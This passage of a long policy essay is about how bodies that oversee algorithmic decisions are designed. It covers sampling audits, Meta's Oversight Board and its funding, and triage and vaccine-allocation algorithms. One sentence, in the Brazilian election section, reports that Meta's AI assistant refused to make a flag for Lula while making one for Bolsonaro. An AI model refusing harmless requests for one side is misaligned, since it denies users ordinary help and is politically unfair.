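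These organisations look for posts that they think break the rules. The body disagreed with the platform in 84% of digiQ's disputes, partly because digiQ chose its examples carefully. This selection also affects comparisons between platforms. For posts that users had reported as hate speech, the body overturned TikTok's decisions 83% of the time and YouTube's 58%. TikTok may be worse at finding hate speech, or the groups may have sent clearer examples from TikTok.

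### What 3,000 random decisions can show

To estimate an error rate, the body has to let chance choose the decisions it reviews. The number it needs depends on the expected error rate, *p*, and the margin of error it will accept, *m*:

Sample size = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

The 1.96 gives 95% confidence, meaning that about 95 out of 100 samples drawn this way would produce a range containing the true rate. For an error rate of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, the calculation is

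1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,012

A small body can supervise millions of decisions by checking a random sample, which can be practically the same size whether the platform made a million decisions or a billion. At ten minutes each, one reviewer could check 3,012 decisions in about 500 hours, or roughly three months. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content in 2,907 disputes in a year. Reviewing that many randomly chosen removals from one platform would have taken a similar amount of work, and would have shown how often that platform removes posts wrongly.

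The sample must be much larger if the body wants to estimate error rates for particular groups. If 5% of a platform's decisions concern posts in Slovak, a sample of 3,012 will contain about 150 of them and perhaps three mistakes, far too few for a useful estimate. To get the same precision in each of ten languages, the body needs about 30,000 decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 3% error rate in one group and 2% in another, it needs about 3,800 decisions from each group. The extra work is often worthwhile because, as the Dangerous Speech Project's *Content moderation needs auditing at scale starting with Israel and Palestine* points out, companies can enforce a neutral rule very differently on different groups.

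Auditors' own mistakes also distort the results. If the true error rate is 2% but auditors wrongly object to 1% of correct decisions, they will report a rate of nearly 3%. A larger sample won't fix this. Two people should check each decision separately, and a third should settle any disagreement.

A sample of removals also says nothing about missed violations, which require a separate sample of posts that the platform left up.

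### The fault no appeal would have exposed

Even a perfect sample of decisions can miss a fault in the rule that produced them. The care-management tool that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019 used cost as a stand-in for need. If auditors had checked 3,000 of its decisions against the hospital's thresholds, they would probably have found nothing wrong. The tool also predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so a test of its accuracy would have shown no obvious problem.

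An appeal wouldn't have exposed the fault either, because correcting one patient's bills or diagnoses wouldn't have changed what the tool predicted. To find it, the researchers needed the scores and health records of both the people the programme had accepted and those it had passed over. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare call the data a "rare opportunity" to measure racial disparities in an algorithm and find their cause. An oversight body needs a legal or contractual right to such data, because an operator may not volunteer it.

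To see how the disparity affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This more than doubled the Black share of patients who qualified automatically. US health systems applied this software to about 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*. The size of the disparity may have differed between hospitals, because the study covered one tool at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes.

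The developer then repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. At equal scores, this reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients by 84%. The team used the same kind of data and training method, and changed only what the model predicted. Correcting scores one patient at a time would have required thousands of appeals and left the fault in place.

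A small body could run a similar check. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested an audit method called AEquity on the same problem. With records of only 1,024 patients, the method could identify the least biased prediction target. Researchers already knew about this fault, however. An unknown one would be harder to find because auditors would first have to think of the right comparison, such as cost with illness, just as someone had to think of comparing liver scores by age.

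### Dividing the work

A body can combine all three methods without a huge staff. The table gives an invented budget for 12 reviewers, who work about 20,000 hours a year between them.

| Work | Amount in a year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent cases | 30, at 100 hours each | 3,000 |
| Appeals | 24,000, at half an hour each | 12,000 |
| Random audits | 15,000 decisions, each checked by two people for ten minutes | 5,000 |

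Auditing about 3,000 decisions in each of five languages would give an error rate for each language. Appeals still take up most of the body's time because an audit helps very few people directly. If a platform makes a million removals and 2% are wrong, 20,000 people have a valid complaint, and a sample of 3,000 will include about 60 of them.

Staff should label each appeal by rule, language and type of content, and look for clusters every month. If several users complain that their cancer pictures were removed, for example, the body could draw a random sample of 500 removed medical pictures to estimate how common the mistake is. If the rule is clear and the classifier is misapplying it, the operator needs to fix the classifier, and a precedent would add little. If the reviewers can't agree on what the rule allows, the body should settle the question in a published ruling on one of the cases.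 A new sample a few months later would show whether the mistakes had become less common.

For a system that allocates care or organs, the body should also compare every year the system's scores with patients' later health, broken down by age, sex and ethnicity. It should do this even if nobody has complained, because patients rarely know how the system scored anyone else.

When the body finds a widespread fault, the operator should reopen every decision the fault affected, including those that nobody contested. The body can handle large numbers of similar appeals in much the same way. If 2,000 people dispute removals by the same classifier, the body could decide a random sample of 200 cases. If most of those removals are wrong, the platform should restore all 2,000 posts and have a person check each one before any is removed again.

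## What keeps the body independent, and who holds it to account?

When an oversight body finds a widespread fault and asks the operator to reopen every affected decision, the work costs the operator money. That operator often pays the body's staff and helped write its rules. Almost every such body calls itself independent, so it is more useful to ask five questions whose answers an outsider can check.

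| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes members? | People outside the operator, who can remove members only for misconduct | The operator, at any time |
| Who pays, and for how long? | The body already holds several years' money | The operator decides each year, or pay depends on results |
| Who chooses the cases? | The body, from complaints and its own samples | The operator |
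| Who controls the information? | The body can demand records and run its own tests | The operator decides what to send |
| Do the rulings bind? | Yes, and someone outside the operator checks | The operator can ignore them without saying why |

A body can do well on one question and badly on another. For instance, WISeR's contractors have real power over claims, but they earn more when Medicare pays for less care.

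### Appointments to Meta's Oversight Board

In October 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, created a trust to fund the Oversight Board. The trust owns a company in Delaware that employs the staff and signs contracts with the Board's members. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists six individual trustees, including a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School. A charter sets out the Board's authority and scope, and bylaws cover its procedures.

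Facebook chose up to four founding members of the Oversight Board. Under the company agreement (Oversight Board, 2023), the Board and Meta have since chosen new members together, and the trustees formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, for at most nine years. The Board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). The members choose their own co-chairs, subject to appointment by the trustees (Carozza and San Martín, *Oversight Board Leadership Update*).

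Meta has no vote on removing a member. Under the 2023 agreement, the managers of the Board's company, who were then the trustees, could end a member's contract for failing to meet its terms or the code of conduct. The agreement forbids the managers to interfere with the Board's judgement on cases. These rules protect members well against dismissal for an unwelcome ruling.

Renewal is a weaker point because the agreement gives Meta a part in renewing members as well as choosing them, so a member who hopes for another term has some reason not to annoy the company. Meta and a majority of the Board must both agree to any change to the charter, so Meta can't weaken it alone and the Board can't extend its own remit without Meta's consent.

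The agreement also lets Meta nominate the Board's director and dictate the terms of members' contracts if the bank that serves as corporate trustee ever has to stand in for the individual trustees. This is unlikely with six trustees in place, but it makes the Board's protection depend on keeping those seats filled.

### A trust protects only the money already in it

The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back what it has paid in. Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* gives the first two commitments as $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022. For the next round, which covered the years to 2027, Reuters reported at least $35 million a year in a 2025 article but at least $30 million a year in a 2026 article.

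In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had told Board members it might stop paying after 2028. The sources said Meta had already cut funding significantly and was referring fewer cases and policy questions, and that staff expected more layoffs. The next month, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced that the Board had enough money to operate through 2028. The addition was $13 million, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. That is less than half the lower yearly figure for the previous round. Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026) reported that only half of the money for 2028 had reached the Board by then.

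The trust protects the Board from sudden punishment, but Meta could still punish it slowly by no longer refilling the trust. Nothing in the public record shows that worries about money have changed a ruling. In September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove two deepfakes, and in October it criticised Meta's handling of elections. But financial pressure could also affect which cases the Board declines to take, and nobody outside would notice.

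The obvious remedy is a second source of income. The Board has tried to work with AI companies, but this would require changes to its governing documents, and Tolomia reports that Meta has not moved forward with the idea. Meta can therefore stop the Board from finding another funder. The Board can still do unpaid research, and in July 2026 it published a study of how AI models may restrict free expression. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the study included one of Meta's models and that the company had "no role" in it.

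A founding document could require the trust to hold three years' budget at the start of every year, which would be $90 million for a body that costs $30 million a year. If the operator stopped paying after a ruling it disliked, the body could continue for three years, long enough for every sitting member to finish a three-year term. Members would then not need to think about the next payment when deciding a case.

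### Choosing cases and getting the facts

The Board does well at choosing individual cases independently. Of the 558,235 cases submitted in 2024, Meta referred only eight, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*. The Board issued 65 decisions that year and chose for itself which appeals to hear.

The Oversight Board has much less freedom to examine whole policies than individual posts. It can write a policy advisory opinion only if Meta requests one, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* explains. Otherwise it has to wait for a post that raises the issue, and some issues never come up that way. For example, a user can appeal the removal of a post, but not a decision to stop looking for a whole category of violations.

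Access to information is a bigger problem. The Board regularly asks Meta for data to show whether the company has carried out its recommendations. Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board* reports that Meta isn't always forthcoming, and that the Board sometimes turns to research tools that Meta also runs, such as the Meta Content Library.

Meta claims that its AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, a figure that comes from internal tests, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). Meta's public statements don't explain what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered, and nobody outside the company has verified the result.

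Outside groups can't fill the gap. Repro Uncensored's count of 657 incidents includes 143 on other companies' platforms, according to Infobae. Of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, the group could document a reply in only 98, and it is unclear whether humans wrote those replies.

### Two ways to count compliance

The Board has made more than 200 rulings on individual posts, but no law requires Meta to keep its promise to obey them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that the rulings "technically bind no one" and that the Board exists at the whim of its creator. A founding document could partly answer this criticism by giving the affected user a contractual right to enforce a ruling.

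Most of the Board's influence over the system must come from its advisory recommendations. The Board counts 74% of its 317 recommendations as implemented, in progress or describing work Meta says it already does. The table breaks down that figure as of August 2025.

| Status in the Board's count | Number | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta did it | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta did part of it | 47 | 15% |
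| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta claims to have done it, or to do it already, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% |
| Declined | 34 | 11% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

The rows don't quite match the headline. They add up to 315, and the top four come to 77%, not 74%. This small difference matters less than what makes up the total. Published evidence showed that only about one recommendation in five was fully implemented, and one in three was at least partially implemented.

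Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. Its own figure of 80% includes recommendations it has only agreed to explore. Exploration can end in refusal, and the Board's table lists 12 recommendations that Meta declined after assessing whether they were feasible. Meta's percentage therefore measures how often it has not declined a recommendation. The Board's percentage combines proven implementation, reported progress and claims that rest on Meta's word.

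The Board and Meta also disagree about when a recommendation is finished. The Board attaches a test to many of its recommendations, and Meta marks some recommendations "complete" without meeting their tests. After Meta announced that it would replace CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to track posts, the Board asked it to give former users access to the new Content Library within three weeks of applying. To meet the test, Meta had to share a full list of those users and how long each had waited. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, described its improvements to the application process, and closed the recommendation.

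The Board also wanted a survey in which at least 75% of researchers agreed that the new tool let them continue their work. In its update, Meta mentioned feedback and a public log of changes but no such survey, and it marked that item complete too. Meta also marked complete the COVID-19 opinion's recommendation for a separate report on governments' requests to remove health misinformation. It pointed to its existing reports and conceded that they don't highlight every such request.

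Meta sometimes refuses more directly. The Board objected to the word "transgenderism" in Meta's revised hate speech rules, but Meta kept it and declined to commit to any substantive change, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*. In other cases Meta simply hasn't done what the Board asked. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board called for public measures of how well Meta protects elections. The Oversight Board (2026) complained in October that Meta still published only activity figures, such as the number of accounts removed.

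A refusal can be justified, and privacy is a reasonable ground for withholding a list of names. A high acceptance rate isn't always a good sign, because a body can raise it by asking for less. An outside evaluator should therefore judge whether Meta met each test, and report separately on the recommendations that would have cost the company most.

### What the Board could do about January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end fact-checking in the United States, loosen its hate speech rules and stop scanning for less severe violations. A co-chair of the Board later called the changes a "surprise". Meta created the Board to help with its hardest decisions about speech, but did not consult it about the company's biggest policy change in years.

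The Board had four hate speech cases open at the time. It delayed its decisions to question Meta about the new rules, and published the decisions in April. It let Meta leave up some controversial posts, including posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms, and ordered it to remove posts containing racist slurs. It criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess the effects of the changes in countries in crisis.

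The Board could not rule on the end of fact-checking through its cases because, as co-chair Paolo Carozza told Engadget, the subject doesn't come up in ordinary appeals. In a case about the 2024 riots in Britain, the Board asked Meta to keep comparing Community Notes with fact-checking and to publish the results. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible. By then it had also asked the Board for an opinion on introducing Community Notes in other countries, ten months after deciding to replace fact-checking in the United States.

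So the Board could change what happened to a few posts, get answers that users couldn't, and make Meta respond in public. It couldn't delay or reverse the new rules. Suppose Meta had been required to give the Board 60 days' notice of any major change and to publish the Board's opinion before the change took effect. Meta would still have made the decision, but it would have been much harder to make without showing any assessment of the harm.

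### Committees that answer to a government

India's Grievance Appellate Committees are public bodies and are more independent of the platforms. The Indian government provided for them by amending its internet rules in October 2022 and set up three in January 2023. A user unhappy with a platform's answer to a complaint has 30 days to appeal, and the committee aims to decide within another 30. Platforms have to comply with its decisions.

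But India's central government appoints all three members of each committee: a serving official and two members who are supposed to be independent. The first chairs came from the home ministry's cybercrime centre, the information ministry and the technology ministry. The government also orders platforms to block posts, so a user whose criticism of a minister has disappeared may have to appeal to people chosen by that minister's colleagues.

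Twitter's Trust and Safety Council had the opposite weakness. Twitter set it up in 2016 as a group of outside organisations to advise on problems such as harassment and child exploitation, but it had no power to decide cases and no money of its own. In December 2022, weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dissolved the council by email shortly before a scheduled meeting.

| | Oversight Board | India's committees | Twitter's council |
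|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Board and Meta choose, trustees appoint | Central government | Twitter |
| Money | Meta, through a trust | Central government | Members volunteered |
| Cases | Board chooses among appeals | Users bring them | None, advice only |
| Binding | Case rulings, by Meta's promise | Yes, by law | No |
| Who could end it | Meta, by no longer funding it | Central government | Twitter, at once |

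The Board's legal trust looks more valuable when compared with Twitter's council, because the Board would still have money, contracts and a legal owner other than Meta if Meta withdrew its support tomorrow. The Indian committees have legal force, but that doesn't make them independent. To be independent, they would need an appointing panel without a majority of ministers, and a rule barring serving officials from cases about speech that the government wants removed.

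### Pressure on individual people

A government can also put pressure on people it doesn't appoint. On 23 December 2025, the US State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans whom it accused of pushing American platforms to censor Americans. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act (DSA), and four leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed, Clare Melford, Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg. Ballon and von Hodenberg run HateAid, a German organisation. Under the DSA, platforms must give priority to HateAid's reports of illegal content.

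The US government presented the travel ban as a defence of free speech. A government can legitimately argue in court, in trade talks or in a public consultation that European rules lead companies to remove posts that are lawful in America. But a travel ban punishes the people on the other side of the argument and warns others who do similar work. Ahmed lived in the United States as a permanent resident, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the authorities from detaining him.

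None of the five sat on an appeal body, but the case matters to such bodies because their members often live in one country and rule on speech in another. A European academic with family or research in the United States might hesitate to order the removal of an American politician's post. There is no evidence that anyone has done so, but a founding document written before 2025 probably doesn't cover the risk. The body can reduce it by paying members' legal costs, letting them take part from any country, and issuing rulings in the name of the whole body.

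### Who reviews the reviewers?

Courts can review some overseers but not others. An Indian user or platform can challenge a committee's order in a High Court, because the committee exercises public power. No court hears appeals from the Oversight Board, whose authority comes from Meta's promise. A small panel of retired judges could hear complaints that a body like the Board had ignored its own procedure. The panel should be able to send a case back but not decide it, because otherwise users would have one more appeal.

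Publishing reasons is the easiest check on an oversight body. It lets outsiders compare rulings and notice when the body changes its mind without explaining why. The Oversight Board usually reports what a minority thought, but not who belonged to it. Naming dissenters would show whether a member always sided with the operator, but it would also let a hostile government identify members to punish. Publishing the minority's full argument without names keeps most of the benefit, and the trustees could review individual voting records in private.

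Under the 2023 agreement, the managers had to assess every Board member each year, and a member could be removed after an unsatisfactory review. The managers also had to write an annual report on the whole Board's performance for the corporate trustee, but the provision didn't require anyone to publish it.

This arrangement has become less clear. In 2023 the co-chairs could attend the managers' meetings but not vote, and the managers could ask them to leave when discussing a member's removal. The Board has since made its co-chairs managers, which gives members more influence over strategy and money. But if the managers still review members, the co-chairs now help to judge the colleagues who chose them, and they should step aside from those decisions.

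External evaluation would add an independent check that none of this provides. The Board and Meta each published a count of compliance, but the Board has an interest in looking effective and Meta in looking cooperative. An evaluator with access to Meta's records could check a sample of 50 recommendations marked complete. It could also give a sample of the Board's old cases to a separate, equally qualified panel to see how often the panel reaches a different result.

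A sunset clause ends a body on a fixed date unless someone renews it. This keeps a useless body from continuing indefinitely, and the deadline is a reason to review the evidence. The clause works badly if the operator alone decides on renewal, because the body then has to please the operator as the date approaches. The Oversight Board has no sunset clause but is in a similar position, because its funding runs out after 2028. The trustees should decide on renewal after an outside evaluation.

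### Does the Board give Meta cover?

In February 2025 more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and civil society groups signed a letter calling on the Board's members to resign together. They argued that Meta was hiding behind "an oversight board that has no real power" (Engadget, *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*). The experiments on legitimacy give this argument some support. People rated an expert panel highly while knowing almost nothing about its members, so a company could gain that approval from a board it mostly ignored.

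Against this stands a record of changes that affected a lot of people.

| What Meta changed after the Board's advice | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Let users complete a lesson instead of receiving a strike for a first, less serious violation | Nearly 3 million people began the lesson in three months, and at least 80% finished |
| Labelled AI-generated content | Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items in 29 days |
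| Answered reports from its network of trusted organisations faster | Share resolved within five days rose from 69% to 81% in two years |
| Allowed posts that raise awareness of sexual harassment by showing it | More than 15,000 items identified in three months |
| Relaxed its ban on calling certain people "shaheed" ("martyr") | 19.5% more widely viewed posts a day used the word |

Some of these figures are better evidence than others. The lesson is the clearest success, since well over two million people avoided a strike through a procedure that Meta adopted after the Board suggested it. The number of labelled items measures how many labels Meta applied, not whether viewers understood them or became harder to fool. The increase in posts containing "shaheed" is based on two periods with different news from the Middle East, so the rule may explain only part of it.

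All these changes were also fairly easy for Meta to accept. Most of them let users say more or face fewer penalties, and none blocked anything the company's leaders had decided to do. When the Board criticised the January 2025 policy, Meta replied publicly but did almost nothing else in response.

The critics are therefore right that the Board can't restrain Meta on a question its leaders care about, but they haven't shown that resigning would help. Users would lose a Board that has gained experience in making Meta explain itself over more than 200 rulings, and nothing suggests that Meta would restore its old rules in response. The coalition hoped that a mass resignation would increase public pressure, but Twitter dissolved its council days after three members resigned in protest and did not bring it back.

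A better safeguard against giving the operator undeserved legitimacy is for the body to publish its own failures. Each year it should list the information it requested but didn't get, the policies it wanted to review but couldn't, and the recommendations the operator closed without meeting the test. The operator should have to link to that list wherever it mentions the body. If the list shows that the operator has disobeyed binding rulings or withheld evidence on important cases, the members should resign, because staying would mislead the public.

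### Minimum terms for a founding document

An operator can often get around a single safeguard. Secure funding does little for a body that can't obtain records, and a right to records won't last if the operator can replace anyone who exercises it. The terms below are for a body that an operator funds. A public body would need the same protection against ministers.

| Subject | Minimum term |
|---|---|
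| Appointment | A panel that the operator doesn't control chooses members and decides on renewals. The operator may object, with published reasons, but has no veto. |
| Removal | Only for listed misconduct or failure to do the work, after a chance to answer, and never because of a ruling. |
| Money | The trust holds three years' budget at the start of each year. The body may accept other funders without the operator's consent. |
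| Cases | The body chooses its cases, draws its own random samples and can review any rule or system without an invitation. |
| Information | The operator supplies records within 30 days and lets the body run its own tests. If it doesn't, the complainant gets a default decision. |
| Rule changes | The operator gives 60 days' notice of major changes and publishes the body's opinion before they take effect, with a narrow exception for emergencies. |
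| Effect | Affected people can enforce case rulings as a contract. The operator answers recommendations within 60 days, and an outside evaluator decides which are complete. |
| Outside pressure | The body pays legal costs for members whom a government or litigant targets over their work, and lets them sit from any country. |
| Accountability | The body publishes its reasons, its dissents and a yearly list of what it was refused. An outside evaluation takes place every three years. |
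| Closure | The operator can't end the body alone. The trustees decide after a published evaluation, and enough money remains to finish open cases. |

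## What should happen when there is no time to deliberate?

Consulting people about an allocation rule takes months. But a patient who can't breathe may need a ventilator within the hour, and a campaign that loses its advertising two weeks before an election needs an answer in days. An oversight body that consults first will answer too late, but if it skips the consultation, a bad rule can affect thousands of people before anyone questions it.

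Emergencies are usually predictable enough that an oversight body can debate the rule beforehand, so that the people on duty only have to apply it. Hospitals had known for years that a pandemic could leave them short of ventilators, and election dates are set long in advance.

### Ventilator rules written in advance

American states and hospitals have plans for such shortages, called crisis standards of care. These plans set out how care may differ from normal in a disaster and how to choose between patients when there isn't enough equipment for everyone. In 2020, many hospitals drew on a model policy by Douglas White and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh.

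The policy moved the choice from the treating doctor to a triage officer with a small team. The doctor could then keep acting for their own patient, while the team compared patients it wasn't treating. Each patient received points for their risk of dying in hospital, based on the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems. Patients whom doctors expected to die soon even after successful treatment received extra points. Patients with the fewest points had priority, and the team reassessed everyone on a ventilator at intervals.

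Families could appeal the first decision only by claiming that the team had miscalculated the score or misused a tie-breaker. A committee of people who had not made the decision would rule quickly, by majority. Nobody could use an appeal to challenge the policy itself, because another patient might die while the committee debated whether survival should count. The committee was supposed to review the decisions later to check that the process had been fair.

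US hospitals rarely, if ever, had to choose between patients in this way, so their experience shows little about how well triage teams work. Researchers could still test the score, and in 2021 Robert Raschke and colleagues applied it to 675 patients on ventilators with COVID-19 pneumonia. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the score ranked the pair correctly 59% of the time, compared with 66% for age alone and 50% for chance. States had agreed in advance on a measure that barely worked for COVID-19, so even a rule settled beforehand needs a fresh test once the emergency arrives.

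### The complaints about disability

Some of the plans also discriminated. A 2010 Alabama document described people with severe intellectual disabilities or moderate to severe dementia as unlikely candidates for a ventilator. In March 2020, disability groups complained to the Office for Civil Rights, which enforces discrimination law in American health care. Alabama withdrew the document within about two weeks. It had been in place for a decade, so the state had had time to find the fault.

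Pennsylvania revised its guidelines that April, removing criteria that automatically gave people with particular disabilities lower priority and requiring triage teams to assess each patient individually on objective medical evidence. Agreements with Tennessee and Utah that summer went further. The two states stopped using long-term survival to rank patients, told hospitals not to reassign ventilators that patients had brought from home, and allowed changes to the scoring where a disability would distort it.

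SOFA scores can be distorted because they include a test of consciousness that gives points for speech. A fully alert woman who has never been able to speak scores 11 out of 15 on that test. SOFA counts this as two points of brain failure, which could be enough to put her behind another patient. Doctors may not notice the problem because the test works well for most people, but someone who can't speak would probably spot it on reading the form.

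### Stanford's first 5,000 vaccine doses

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a university hospital system in California, had 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine for its staff. A committee had created an algorithm to allocate them ethically, according to *Why would we second guess the algorithm* on SorryWatch, a blog about public apologies. The algorithm allocated seven doses to residents and fellows, the doctors in training who were treating many of the COVID-19 patients. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports that about 1,300 residents and fellows missed out.

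The formula gave points based on age, how common COVID-19 was among staff in the same job and department, and the state's guidelines, according to a description obtained by *MIT Technology Review*. Residents received zero points for "location" because they move between departments and had none assigned, according to an email described in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). They also received fewer points because they were young.

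A simplified formula with invented numbers shows how the two faults combined. Suppose each person's score is their age divided by 100, plus a figure between 0 and 1 for infections where they work. A 64-year-old administrator working from home for a department rated 0.10 scores 0.74. A 29-year-old resident on COVID-19 wards rated 0.80 should score 1.09, but her location field is blank and the program treats a blank as zero, so she scores 0.29.

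According to Government Technology, the epidemiologist Whitney Robinson saw a problem with the design itself, because Stanford had prioritized by age within a group that was first in line due to its exposure to the virus. Older people are more likely to die of COVID-19, so age is a good reason to vaccinate someone early in the general population. But among hospital staff, it can put an executive who is at home ahead of a young doctor working in intensive care.

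According to *MIT Technology Review*, Tim Morrison, a director at Stanford's hospital, told protesters that ethicists and infectious disease experts had worked on the algorithm for weeks. He also admitted that it "clearly didn't work".

Running the formula on the real staff list and counting the doses by job would have exposed the fault within an hour. If Stanford had drawn names at random from, say, 20,000 workers, about 325 of the 5,000 doses would have gone to residents and fellows. The formula gave them seven, a gap so large that no statistical test was needed to see it. The same run could have counted the people with no recorded location and shown where the formula ranked ten staff who obviously belonged near the top.

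But someone also needed the authority to stop the list from being released. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) quotes a letter in which the chief residents wrote that, as they understood it, the hospital had found the error on Tuesday and still released the list unrevised on Thursday. More than 200 residents and fellows protested on Friday. Stanford apologised and within a week had a new method that gave more weight to exposure in clinical settings, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020).

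Stanford could have avoided the error without delaying any vaccinations. Nurses in intensive care would qualify under any sensible rule, so the hospital could have started with them while someone corrected the rest of the list.

### The Oversight Board's fast track

An ordinary case at the Oversight Board can take about six months. The Board has up to 90 days to select it and then aims to decide it within another 90. Urgent cases can go through an expedited procedure with a 30-day limit. When the Board launched this procedure in February 2023, it said it could publish a ruling within 48 hours.

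Under the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), Meta can refer an urgent case to the Board, whose co-chairs decide whether to accept it and set a deadline. A panel of five members then rules without a vote of the full Board. At least one panel member must come from the region the post mainly affects. The panel takes no public comments and may shorten or drop the user's chance to make a statement. Until the panel rules, Meta can leave the post up or take it down.

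Under the Oversight Board's (2025) bylaws, the co-chairs can also fast-track a case the Board has already selected, but only if Meta consents. Meta can therefore prevent a quick review of its own disputed decision.

The Board first used the procedure in December 2023, for two videos from the war between Israel and Hamas. One showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's classifier removed it from Instagram, and an automated system rejected the user's appeal. The panel ruled within 12 days of announcing the case. By then the post was more than a month old, and Meta had restored it behind a warning screen.

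After Hamas's attack on 7 October, Meta lowered the confidence threshold at which its classifiers removed content from the region. It meant this to be temporary, but had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*. Meta did not issue strikes when it automatically removed copies of videos that its staff had judged to break its rules. This was a sensible precaution because it kept a mistaken removal from leading to an account suspension, but it didn't restore the video.

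Meta accepted both rulings but planned no specific policy changes to its automated moderation, as The Daily Beast's *Meta Oversight Board Reverses Decision to Take Down 2 Israel-Hamas Videos* reports. The procedure therefore settled two posts fairly quickly but left Meta in control of the thresholds, which affected far more people.

### An Instagram account on a day of protest

On 17 October 2026, people across the United States joined "No Kings" protests against President Trump. At about 1 pm Eastern time, Meta's automated systems disabled the movement's Instagram account. The account came back about two hours later, but its administrators couldn't post for hours after that, according to Common Dreams' *Fears of Big Tech Censorship Grow After Meta Suspends No Kings*.

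Meta apologised, and its explanation changed. It first told the organisers it had "made a bad call". Its spokesman Andy Stone then said very frequent posting, sharing or commenting can trigger automated systems. Later he said the spike had mainly been in the account's "reading" behaviour, as The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports. Automated systems might well flag an account as abnormal when many volunteers use it on a protest day. Meta has published nothing that lets an outsider check whether this happened, and one of the organisers said the explanation didn't fit the facts.

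Meta could easily reverse the suspension, but it still did permanent harm because the two-hour response took up part of the only afternoon that mattered. In an ordinary week, two hours would be a good response time.

In a statement three days later, the Oversight Board's co-chairs asked why the account was not in cross-check, Meta's programme that adds human review before it acts against certain users. Adding the account would probably have helped, but a list protects only the groups that Meta thinks of in advance. According to the Oversight Board, Meta began allowing some hostage footage from accounts on its cross-check lists in October 2023, and took almost four more weeks to allow it from everyone else. A rule against automatically disabling any large account on the day of an election or a mass protest would also cover a movement that started last month.

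### Lula's campaign and the Brazilian court

Brazil voted for a president on 4 October 2026, with a runoff on 25 October between President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. In late September, Meta temporarily disabled the account Lula's campaign used to buy Facebook ads, and the campaign said it got no clear explanation, according to Mundo Now's *Meta Blocks Lula's Ads Days Before Election* (2026). On 9 and 10 October, the campaign couldn't pay to promote Instagram posts for almost 24 hours. Meta blamed a global fault in its ad system. In tests, Meta's AI assistant had also refused to make a flag for Lula but made one for Bolsonaro.

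Lula's coalition went to the electoral court. Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze said there was no conclusive evidence of deliberate manipulation, but ordered Meta to treat the two campaigns equally. Meta could not block advertising accounts without human review, and had two hours to justify any restriction to the court. Each day of disobedience would cost 500,000 reais. The full court unanimously confirmed the order, which expired with the runoff, as Infobae's *La Justicia electoral de Brasil ordena a Meta dar el mismo trato* (2026) reports.

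On 18 October Bellizze gave Meta 24 hours to prove it had complied, or the daily fine could double. Meta had given technical reasons for delaying some steps. Bellizze replied that a company disobeys the court when it replaces the court's deadlines with its own, especially in a case that depends on timing, according to Jovem Pan's *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta comprovar igualdade entre campanhas*. Meta denied favouring either candidate. The Oversight Board's co-chairs blamed overenforcement of Meta's fraud rules and said the company's expert reviewers should have handled the accounts.

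Lula won. On 10 November the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais for missing deadlines and giving incomplete or generic answers, some in another language. Diario de Pernambuco's *TSE multa Meta por não respeitar tratamento igualitário entre Lula e Flávio* (2026) reports that the court did not find that Meta had deliberately helped Bolsonaro. Meta said it had complied in full.

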